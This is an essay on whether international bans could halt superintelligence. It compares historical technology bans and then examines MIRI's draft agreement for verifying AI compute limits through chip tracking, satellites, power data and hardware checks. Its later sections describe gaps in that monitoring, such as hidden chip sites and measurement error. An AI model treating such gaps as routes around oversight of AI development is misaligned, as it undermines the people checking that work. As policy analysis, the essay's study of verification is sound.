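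Jacobstein thinks that adding productive nanosystems to weapons treaties could be a mistake, because these systems resemble chemistry more than chemical weapons. He thinks a treaty might reasonably cover particular military applications, and he warns that new nanotechnology weapons may fall outside the existing treaties.

Compliance with any of these proposals would be hard to verify. Nuclear inspectors look for uranium, enrichment plants and radioactive traces, which are hard to hide. Hughes argues that dangerous biological and nanotechnology research could use facilities "an order of magnitude less easily detected" than those needed for a nuclear weapon. A right to inspect any site at any time is of little use to inspectors who don't know which of many thousands of small laboratories to visit. Hughes therefore wanted to add automated monitoring, including Freitas's satellites, and to have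 intelligence agencies search scientific publications for researchers whose work might become dangerous.

This argument is convincing for biology, where small laboratories already do advanced work. It is less certain for molecular nanotechnology, because nobody knows what a laboratory that could build a nanofactory would look like. A microscope that moves single atoms fits in one room, but chip manufacturing, which now makes the most complex products at this scale, needs some of the largest and most expensive factories in the world. If the first nanofactory required a comparable effort, inspectors could find it easily. Later ones might be small enough to hide, especially if people could copy the first.

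### What existing law covers

Governments have regulated nanomaterials mostly as chemicals and consumer products. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis, describes the materials' health and environmental effects as the only nanotechnology policy issue on which a broad consensus seemed to be forming. Activists worried about pollution, and businesses worried that frightened customers would reject their products, so both had reason to want safety research.

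Since 2020 the European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, has required companies to describe the nanoscale forms of substances they register and provide safety data on those forms. EU rules also require cosmetics and food labels to put the word "nano" beside nanoscale ingredients. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency ordered manufacturers in 2017 to report on the nanoscale chemicals they made. International rules are weaker. Hughes notes that the World Trade Organization's agreement on food and health standards applies to trade in nanomaterials, but it encourages countries to follow common standards and has no means of enforcing them.

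Chemicals law would handle a self-copying machine badly because it treats the amount a company makes or imports as a rough guide to how much people will encounter. REACH registration, for example, generally begins at one tonne a year. Freitas's smallest replicator weighs less than two billionths of a billionth of a kilogram. If it escaped and copied itself every 100 seconds, the copies would together weigh a tonne in under two hours, though the company would have made almost none of that material itself. Any registration file would describe the material's toxicity, not what the machine could do.

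The EU's law on genetically modified organisms covers things that reproduce and requires permission to release them. But it defines an organism as a "biological entity", which probably leaves out a machine made of diamond. Lawmakers could close this gap by regulating everything that copies itself, but Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that self-replication is a poor way to judge risk. A machine may be harmless outdoors if it can copy itself only from purified ingredients, and a factory could make weapons without being able to copy itself. A better legal test would be the one in the Foresight guidelines, which is whether a machine can reproduce in a natural environment without human help.

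Parliaments have had little reason to pass laws restricting advanced nanotechnology, because it does not exist yet. The lack of such laws also matters little for a singularity, since they would not restrict AI research.

### The appeal against mirror-image bacteria

Biologists have recently tried to stop another self-copying technology before it exists. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things overwhelmingly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium. It could then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and spread without the usual natural checks. The Straits Times reports that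 several of the scientists had previously regarded creating mirror organisms as a long-term goal. They estimated that creating them was at least ten years away.

Institutions responded fairly quickly. *Mirror Life*, a brief on the danger published in March 2026 by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, recommends international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. UNESCO's bioethics committee has joined many scientists in calling for a global moratorium. In July the United States prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms under the *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), issued by ASPR, the health department's office for emergency preparedness. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in such rules, points out that the policy is not a general ban on privately funded work and that such a ban would require further legislation.

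Researchers seem to be holding back even without a binding global ban. According to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, from July 2026, no group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism, although the EU, the United States and China had funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. But nobody could have completed one in 2026 anyway, so this restraint has not been seriously tested.

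Giving up mirror bacteria also means losing unusually little. Mirror-image molecules can make longer-lasting medicines, but a living mirror bacterium has hardly any use. The chemist Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that this makes the debate easier than for technologies that are both very useful and very dangerous. In the payoff example for two rival states, the gain from breaking the halt, *B*, would be close to zero, much smaller than for AI, and probably smaller than *R*, the value of keeping the halt. If so, cheating would leave a state worse off even if the risk of catastrophe were low.

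Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warn that a government or group might still try to create mirror life because it rejects the scientific concerns or believes it could control mirror life as a weapon. They recommend that the United States work with China on shared risk assessments and promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. The promise makes sense because having a mirror bacterium would not protect a country from somebody else's. Chalmers's audience at West Point reasoned the other way about AI, treating the possibility that rivals would develop it as a reason not to hold back.

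Scientists disagree about which steps toward a mirror cell should be forbidden. Some would allow a mirror ribosome because it could make useful molecules cheaply, while others think it would bring a mirror cell too close. Oehm wants the line drawn well short of the final step, so that crossing it slightly would not be a disaster. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a meeting where Gérard Escher, an adviser to that Geneva science-diplomacy foundation, argued for a few clear and narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework. One proposal would limit how much mirror DNA companies may make and sell, perhaps allowing a few genes but not most of a genome. Another would use the Biological Weapons Convention.

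Verifying a ban would also require a way to detect mirror molecules or cells, and participants at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) asked which existing or new tools could do this. A few scientists doubt that the danger justifies so much effort. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for mirror bacteria escaping the immune system is weak, and that several common antibiotics should still work against them. Nobody can fully settle how dangerous mirror bacteria would be without creating them, though experiments on mirror molecules can reduce the uncertainty.

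Two years after the appeal, even a ban that would require giving up almost nothing has not become binding international law. The scientists' ten-year estimate may be too long. According to the Straits Times, Amodei argued in January 2026 that an AI system more capable than any then available could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium. Delaying AI development would give negotiators more time to agree on a ban.

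## What earlier bans on technology achieved

The appeal against mirror bacteria is too recent to show whether scientists and governments will keep to it. Older bans have decades-long records, and people on both sides of the AI debate cite them. The main things to compare are what each ban prohibited, how people discovered breaches, what happened to violators, and how long the ban held.

### The Baruch Plan

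The most ambitious proposal, a 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, never came into force. Early that year, the US State Department asked a group of experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy, and they concluded that inspections alone would not be enough. Under their plan, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe it in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a United Nations agency would own the raw materials for bombs, run every dangerous plant and do the research itself, while governments could still operate power stations. The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have a large head start on a bomb if the arrangement collapsed. A government caught running its own uranium mine would be in breach whatever it said the uranium was for, which would have made the rule much easier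 to apply than a ban on weapons alone.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN, and Baruch changed it. According to Williams (2005), Baruch told the delegates in June 1946 that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". His version promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, which no great power could veto. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have collected the information and then walked away. Five days later, the Soviet Union responded with a proposal that put disarmament first. Countries would destroy all their atomic bombs within three months, punish violators under their own laws, and keep the veto.

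On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's main demands by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, but a news report from that day, in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, shows that the commission was only making recommendations to the council.) The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, and the US Department of Energy's *International control* says it was a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

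Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that the plan would probably have failed even without some of its problems. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed Soviet military secrets. Neither government much wanted an agreement. By the middle of 1946 American officials were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* notes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think a deal possible or desirable. The veto took up much of the argument but may have mattered least. Critics pointed out at the time that if a great power broke the agreement, the others could go to war without a vote.

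American officials also overrated their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Many of his colleagues saw little reason to trade the bomb away because they expected a long American monopoly, but it lasted only four years. Trump gives a similar reason for not slowing AI development, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

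*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. China would have the same objection to Miotti's proposal to use the West's control over advanced chips.

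The plan does offer some encouragement to people who want a ban, because less than a year after Hiroshima, the only country with the bomb officially proposed giving it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was possible because a terrible war and a spectacular new weapon had made ordinary politics seem inadequate. But the support was shallow and faded within months. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that governments worried about superintelligence may do better with narrower measures than with a single world monopoly. Governments ended up taking roughly that narrower approach to nuclear weapons.

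### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, forbids its members to acquire nuclear weapons, except for the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which already had them. The other members may use nuclear power, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting material to bombs. The five nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament.

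In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Council for a Livable World counts nine today. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. Brookings' *Will Putin’s invasion spur nuclear proliferation?* lists countries that abandoned nuclear weapons or programmes. South Africa dismantled a small arsenal, Argentina and Brazil ended their programmes, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Iraq, Libya and Syria stopped under military or diplomatic pressure.

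The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only partly explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to "a white picket fence", because France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed outside. American promises of protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, and most of the treaty's 191 members probably never wanted one.

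Inspectors at first concentrated on the sites countries declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a member, had run a large secret nuclear programme. Inspections then became more intrusive. In 1992, the inspectors' analysis of samples from North Korea indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear nightmare averted* judges that the inspectors' record compares well with that of national intelligence agencies that have hundreds of times their budget.

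In 1992 inspectors found strong signs that North Korea was cheating on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but other governments failed to stop it. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, which allows a country to withdraw at three months' notice if it thinks its supreme interests are at stake. It tested a bomb in 2006 and still has nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed. A ban on AI could fail in the same way even if its inspectors did everything right.

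The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is under strain in 2026. A conference to review it ended in May without agreement, the third in a row to fail, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran. According to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, inspectors have not visited three Iranian nuclear sites since American and Israeli forces attacked them in June 2025, and they do not know the exact location of another plant, at Isfahan. Iran has about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from bomb grade. In November its Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the authorities to consider leaving the treaty, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026).

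Even so, the ban on new nuclear powers has lasted for 56 years with few failures. But it only limits which countries have nuclear weapons. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) puts the world's stockpile at 12,241 warheads in January 2025. A treaty that let only nine countries have superintelligence, as nine now have nuclear weapons, would not prevent a singularity.

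### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 goes further than the NPT because it bans all members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, though it allows research for medicine and defence. The treaty has no inspectors, so a country that suspects a breach can only consult other members or complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspected country may have a veto.

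The Soviet Union was a member of the Biological Weapons Convention, but its secret weapons programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Hughes mentions work on combining strains of anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola. Ken Alibek, a former leader of the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe the United States had given up its own weapons. This is a severe example of the trust dilemma, because the United States had stopped, but the Soviet Union had no way to check and so had an excuse to continue.

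The first strong hint of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments were suspicious but could not prove anything. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described it, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed. Nobody seriously punished the Soviet Union or Russia.

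During the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. The talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft and left the negotiations, though it stayed in the convention. According to Hughes, the Bush administration wanted to protect companies' trade secrets and keep American biodefence research confidential. The Soviet Union had similarly objected in 1946 to letting foreigners see too much.

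No country openly has a biological weapons programme today, so the convention may have helped to make such weapons disreputable. They are also hard to aim and may infect the side that uses them, so most armies have little reason to want them. The convention has worked reasonably well for countries that don't want the weapons, but in its one major test it did not stop a powerful member that did.

### Asilomar and human cloning

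Scientists have sometimes restricted their own research without a treaty. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a common bacterium given a toxin gene might escape and spread. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with safety rules. The US government issued guidelines in 1976. Scher and colleagues point out that these still prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

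Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, calls the pause effective and universally observed. Nobody inspected laboratories, so universal compliance is hard to confirm, but an ambitious biologist would have gained little by cheating, because publishing the result would have revealed the breach. A breach of the later guidelines did become public. Researchers in San Francisco who were trying to clone the insulin gene used genetic material that the government had not yet approved. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work, but the press reported the story in 1977, which embarrassed them.

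The biologists' pause of 1974 lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, and its organisers had a realistic idea of what would end it. This makes it a good precedent for a short moratorium but not for relinquishment. AI companies also differ from those biologists because they can profit from a discovery without publishing it. Eden expects that a ban on AI would drive research underground, into unmonitored private laboratories. Asilomar is not evidence either way, because nobody banned the whole field.

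The norm against human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. After British scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries made it illegal to create a cloned baby. The United States has no federal ban, and the UN's 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding. Still, no one has confirmed the birth of a cloned person in the 29 years since Dolly was announced. The company Clonaid claimed one in 2002 but never produced evidence. The technical obstacles have since become smaller, and Chinese scientists cloned two monkeys in 2018.

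Fear of punishment may explain part of the restraint on human cloning. In the related field of gene editing, a Chinese court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison after he announced in 2018 that he had altered the genes of twin girls before birth. But cloning also has very little to offer. A clone of a brilliant engineer would take about twenty years to grow up and might not become an engineer, so governments don't have to worry about a rival cloning people first.

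### Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery

In the late eighteenth century Britain tried to keep its textile technology from other countries by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of the skilled workers who could build or run it. Customs officers searched ships, and offenders risked fines and prison. From the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out machines and drawings anyway, and workers emigrated with the designs memorized. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, concealed his trade and sailed to America in 1789, where he soon built the country's first successful water-powered cotton-spinning mill. Britain lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the remaining controls on machinery in 1843.

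Slater's mill opened about twenty years after the English mill its machines were modelled on. The law may have caused some of that delay, but the United States also had to find investors, mechanics and customers. The law was certainly no obstacle by the 1840s, when industrialisation was well under way in several countries.

China had more success with silk. Europeans bought it for centuries but could not make it until smugglers brought silkworm eggs to the Byzantine Empire around 550. Knowing how to unwind a cocoon was useless without silkworms, whereas textile machines were made of wood and iron, which every country had.

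*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on modern export controls, describes how the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon in the 1990s and restricted its export. It argues that controls on AI will likewise lose much of their effect as experts move to the countries that offer them the best rewards and computers. This is a serious problem for a country that wants to keep AI to itself, but less serious for a treaty, because the countries experts might move to would have the same ban.

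The textile case is limited as evidence because Britain wanted its own mills to use the machines and only foreign mills to go without. Foreign governments therefore had no reason to help enforce the ban.

### Two readings of the record

Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, have collected cases of "resisted technological temptations", technologies that seemed to offer a lot but that people held back for a long time. Nuclear power in the United States is one of the main examples. No reactor ordered there after 1978 came into service before 2023, because regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomic. Other examples are research on cooling the planet artificially, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

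The collection is a useful reply to Kurzweil's claim that only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop technical progress. Ordinary agencies, protests and professional norms held these technologies back while the rest of the economy kept growing. One researcher on the project adds that innovation depends on a few places with the right people, money and laws. When regulation drives an industry out of such a place, the work often does not resume elsewhere. On this view, preventing an invention is easier than stopping other countries from copying it. Most of the evidence covers pauses of about fifty years.

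The listed examples are weaker than they appear. France and China kept building reactors, so the American case shows restraint by only one country. Americans could also get electricity from coal and gas, often more cheaply. Nuclear excavation would have spread radioactive fallout, and conventional explosives and bulldozers were available as alternatives.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked together at Epoch AI, drew the opposite conclusion from history. They thought regulation was unlikely to prevent AI from causing explosive economic growth, which they define as growth of about 30% a year or more. Hardly any technology has been able to multiply output tenfold. The closest comparisons they found were Stone Age farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution, and they saw no good evidence that regulation could have done more than delay either. They expect limits on AI to resemble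 nuclear arms control, which has real but incomplete effects, more than the rules that stopped American reactors.

Erdil and Besiroglu offer little historical evidence that bans on technology fail. Nobody is known to have organised a campaign against farming, and their main example, a British law, was an attempt to secure a monopoly. With so few attempts, the lack of successes says little about what a serious attempt could achieve. They argue more convincingly that the more a technology is worth, the more people will pay to get around a ban, and the more pressure governments will feel to lift it. They also concede that AI's dependence on large amounts of computing makes it easier to regulate than they would have thought a decade earlier, and that a frightening failure might push governments to act.

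The two readings are compatible. People have held back technologies that were moderately useful or had good substitutes, but nobody has yet held back one that multiplied output. The remaining disagreement is about which group AI belongs to. Defenders of regulation could once reply that politicians had only heard promises about AI, as their predecessors had heard that nuclear power would be the energy of the future. That reply is weaker now that AI is leading part of the research at Anthropic.

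### Which cases people notice

Any count of successful and failed bans will make bans look less effective than they are, because failures are much easier to see than successes. Smuggled textile machines left mills, court records and rich families, while a technology that nobody developed leaves almost nothing and may not even have a name.

Bans can also be given too much credit. Some abandoned ideas would never have worked even without a ban, and secret breaches look like compliance until someone discovers them. In 1978 a historian could have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, although the Soviet biological weapons programme had already been expanding for several years.

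The choice of what to ban distorts the record most, because governments are much more willing to give up things they do not need. Suppose, for illustration, that 18 of 20 bans on technologies of little value held, but only one of five on technologies of great value. The overall success rate would be 76%, but the rate relevant to banning a very valuable technology would be 20%. The actual cases tend to follow the same pattern. The norm against cloning, which offered almost nothing, has held, while the ban on textile machinery, which offered a fortune, failed.

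### Limits of the nuclear analogy

Nuclear weapons are the most important exception to this pattern, since many governments valued them highly and most still did not acquire them. That is partly why so many writers on AI discuss them. Hatz finds that these writers also recognise large differences between nuclear weapons and AI. A bomb is a specific weapon, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments controlled early nuclear research, but private companies lead in AI. Software is also easier to copy and hide than uranium.

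Zaidi and Dafoe add that restraint is harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. Once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, more nuclear weapons bring it little extra security, but nobody can see a similar point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. The public had also seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki before anyone negotiated over the bomb, while the Hugging Face attack, though alarming, caused no comparable destruction.

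Inspecting AI would also be more awkward than inspecting nuclear power stations. Governments have more reason to keep inspectors out, because access to a country's most advanced AI systems might reveal information about its tanks, aircraft and banks, while a visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about them. The verification methods now under discussion are meant to avoid this problem by monitoring the chips instead of the software.

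Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is still useful, because people can learn even from nuclear policies that would not work for AI. That seems right, provided that they look at why each policy succeeded or failed, such as why the NPT worked and why the Baruch Plan did not. The results alone don't mean much for AI.

### What the successful bans had in common

The table compares the bans that took effect with a hypothetical ban on superintelligence.

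| | Gain from a breach | Scarce material to watch | What stayed legal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons (NPT)** | Large for a country that feels threatened | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Nuclear power | Far fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared |
| **Biological weapons** | Small for most armies | None | Medicine and biodefence | One very large secret breach |
| **Recombinant DNA pause** | Small | None | Most of biology | Held until safety rules replaced it |
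| **Human cloning** | Very small | None | Cloning animals | No confirmed breach |
| **Export of textile machinery** | Very large | None | Use of the machines in Britain | Smugglers defeated it |
| **Superintelligence** | Very large, if the winner can control it | Advanced chips, for now | Today's AI, under most proposals | |

The feature that best fits the successful bans is that cheating brought little gain. Superintelligence shares this feature only if people believe that building it would probably destroy them, in which case it would resemble a germ weapon that infects its owner. If they expect to control it, it looks more like the textile machines. Which precedent applies therefore depends on how likely people think catastrophe is, and their disagreement about this also affects whether a halt is stable.

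The ban on the spread of nuclear weapons is the only one that mostly held despite a large prize, and the scarcity of bomb material helped. Governments could restrict advanced chips as they do enriched uranium, because only a few companies can make them. But chips are already in data centres all over the world, while few countries had the means to make bomb material in 1970. Better algorithms also weaken any limit on chips, whereas no advance has made a bomb possible without uranium or plutonium.

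Bans also lasted better when they left people most of a technology's benefits. The NPT allowed nuclear power, and the Asilomar scientists soon returned to nearly all their experiments. A ban on superintelligence alone could likewise leave today's AI in use. Such a ban would be difficult because ordinary AI products may gradually turn into superintelligence as their owners improve them, whereas improving a power station does not gradually turn it into a bomb.

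The biologists who proposed the 1974 pause were also the people best able to do the dangerous experiments. Similarly, leading AI researchers have signed calls for a prohibition, and the heads of several AI companies have asked for a slowdown. But Berg's group stopped first and then asked others to join, while the companies want everyone to stop together and are still competing in the meantime.

The more successful bans remained useful despite some failures. The NPT still worked after North Korea left, because one more small arsenal did not give every other country a bomb or make further restraint pointless. But a ban meant to prevent a singularity would fail if even one country left and caused one.

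## How a limit on AI would be checked across borders

A country that stays in a treaty and cheats gives the others no warning, unlike one that leaves openly, as North Korea did. The argument for prevention therefore needs its fourth premise, that other parties can detect breaches. The most detailed plan for detecting them is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025, which relies mainly on counting and monitoring chips.

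### The draft agreement

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must first submit all the training code and data and an estimate of the total compute. Training can start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing. Runs below 10^22 need no permission.

Developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many models from before the agreement, and nobody can recall those copies. The draft therefore lets people keep using old models but bans further training of them beyond 10^23 operations.

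These limits are low. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares MIRI's proposal with rivals that would ban training only above 10^25 or 10^27. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. The draft also presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so governments would not have to prove what a developer intended.

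To stop people from breaking the training limit in secret, the draft also limits unmonitored chips. The limit is the computing power of 16 H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022 and that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anyone with more computing power than that in one place or network would have to house the chips at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Owners would still own their chips and could go on running existing models on them.

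The number 16 makes sense given how long a banned training run would take on that many chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision. If each chip reaches 40% of that in practice, 16 of them would do 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, reaching a total of 10^22 in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume 50% use and a less precise number format that the chip handles twice as fast, which cuts the times to about a week and two years. Someone hiding 16 chips could therefore easily train a model that should have been monitored, but would need years to train a banned one.

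An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide policy by consensus. A technical body under it would keep the registers of chips and propose changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

This arrangement reflects the two countries' lead in AI, but it has a serious flaw. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors can make a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site only with the council's consensus, so the United States or China could veto the search for evidence against itself. Baruch, by contrast, had insisted that no great power should be able to veto punishment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself. This is only a partial remedy, because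 the other side would know that something was wrong but not what it was.

If the council agreed to a challenge inspection, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. No country would face more than 20 of these inspections a year unless the council raised the limit.

### Why the chip supply chain makes this conceivable

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three of its plants support the process used for most AI chips. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore see nearly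 every new AI chip, and the large amount of fast memory would help them distinguish AI chips from phone chips.

Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through packaging and testing to a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, while countries outside the agreement would normally get none, which would give them a reason to join.

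The rules for chip-making machines are stricter. Even a member would need the council's consensus to buy them, because a country that built its own factories and then left could keep making chips for years. The council could also cap the world's annual production. This would lengthen breakout time, which is how long a state would need to reach what the agreement forbids after starting to break it.

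China is the most important exception to this concentration. It already makes some notable AI chips and is building up its industry partly to escape foreign controls. Under the draft, it would have to open its chip factories to foreign inspectors. China also claims Taiwan and would object if the island signed as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and propose a similar arrangement for TSMC.

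Evading the monitored factories by building a secret one would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this infeasible today for the most advanced chips because the factories are so large and complex, and they think it will probably remain so for some years.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Monitoring the factories would not track chips that have already left them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and has identified the data centres that house about 15% of the total. Better records would probably identify the owners of most of the remaining chips, but on the order of a million might still have no known owner.

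Governments could learn more than researchers who use public sources. They could require owners to report their chips, demand sales records from manufacturers and distributors, and interview the technicians who build data centres. But sales records reliably show only the first buyer, and a chip may since have passed through several resellers or smugglers.

The table combines Scher and colleagues' timetable for registering chips with what outsiders can see of a site. The training times use their faster assumptions.

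| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to reach 10^24 | Planned deadline for registration | Visibility from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Very hard to hide |
| **10,000** | 28 hours | Day 1 | Usually visible to satellites |
| **1,000** | 12 days | Day 10 | Looks much like other commercial buildings |
| **100** | 117 days | Day 100 | Nothing distinctive |
| **16** | 2 years | Year 2 | Nothing distinctive |

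Except for the largest sites, each deadline falls at about the time a site of that size could complete a banned run. The timetable is more realistic than the agreement's text, which gives countries 120 days to find everything.

Satellites are good at finding large data centres and need no permission from the country below. Ten thousand H100 chips use about 10 megawatts, and their cooling equipment looks out of place on a fairly small building. One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

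Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had turned one into a data centre. This is feasible because there are few smelters. But a site with 100 chips uses about as much power as an ordinary commercial customer, and there are millions of those, too many to inspect.

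All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public research suggests.

A secret site with 1,000 chips is therefore hard to find and could break the limit of 10^24 operations in 12 days. But frontier runs were already larger than that in 2025, and breaking the limit falls far short of building superintelligence. The same site would need more than three years for a run of 10^26 operations.

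A higher limit would be much easier to check, because even 10,000 hidden chips would need over three years to exceed a limit of 10^27 operations. But it would also permit training runs a thousand times as large as the ones MIRI considers prudent. Drafters have to choose between easier checking and a wider safety margin, and MIRI chose the wider margin.

AI chips usually stay in use for only a few years, so a hidden stock will gradually wear out if no new chips escape monitoring.

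### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who have found a chip still need to know what it is computing. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could provide evidence even if the others failed:

1. Security features inside AI chips keep a record of what the chips do.
2. Network taps copy the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the work the operator has declared.
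3. Sensors measure such things as power use, to show how much work the chips have done in total.
4. Whistleblower programmes protect and reward staff who report breaches.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. Intelligence agencies use informants, intercepted communications and computer intrusion.

The technical layers rely on the operator to declare every job the chips run, and on inspectors to rerun a sample and confirm that the declarations are true. If the declared jobs add up to all the work the chips did, the operator can't have run another in secret.

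The sensors would have to measure computation accurately. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10,000 chips do about 10^25 operations in a month. A banned run would take only a tenth of that, so a 10% error in measuring the month's total could hide it. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for rules about thousands of chips running for several months, and it is doubtful whether the same methods could enforce a limit as low as MIRI's.

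Security features inside chips could give the most precise evidence, but inspectors would have to trust the chip's maker and that company's home country. Taps and sensors require less of this trust because governments can add them to existing chips. Somebody still has to design and test them, and build secure computing centres to analyse their data.

Most of the technology for checking a limit on AI is years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware controls by readiness. Physical inspection, power monitoring and cloud companies' billing records are usable now. Meters that count a chip's operations, mathematical proofs of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches all need more research, and they are among the controls a treaty would need most. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop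 such features, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If the companies started in 2027, a treaty could begin to rely on these features between about 2032 and 2035.

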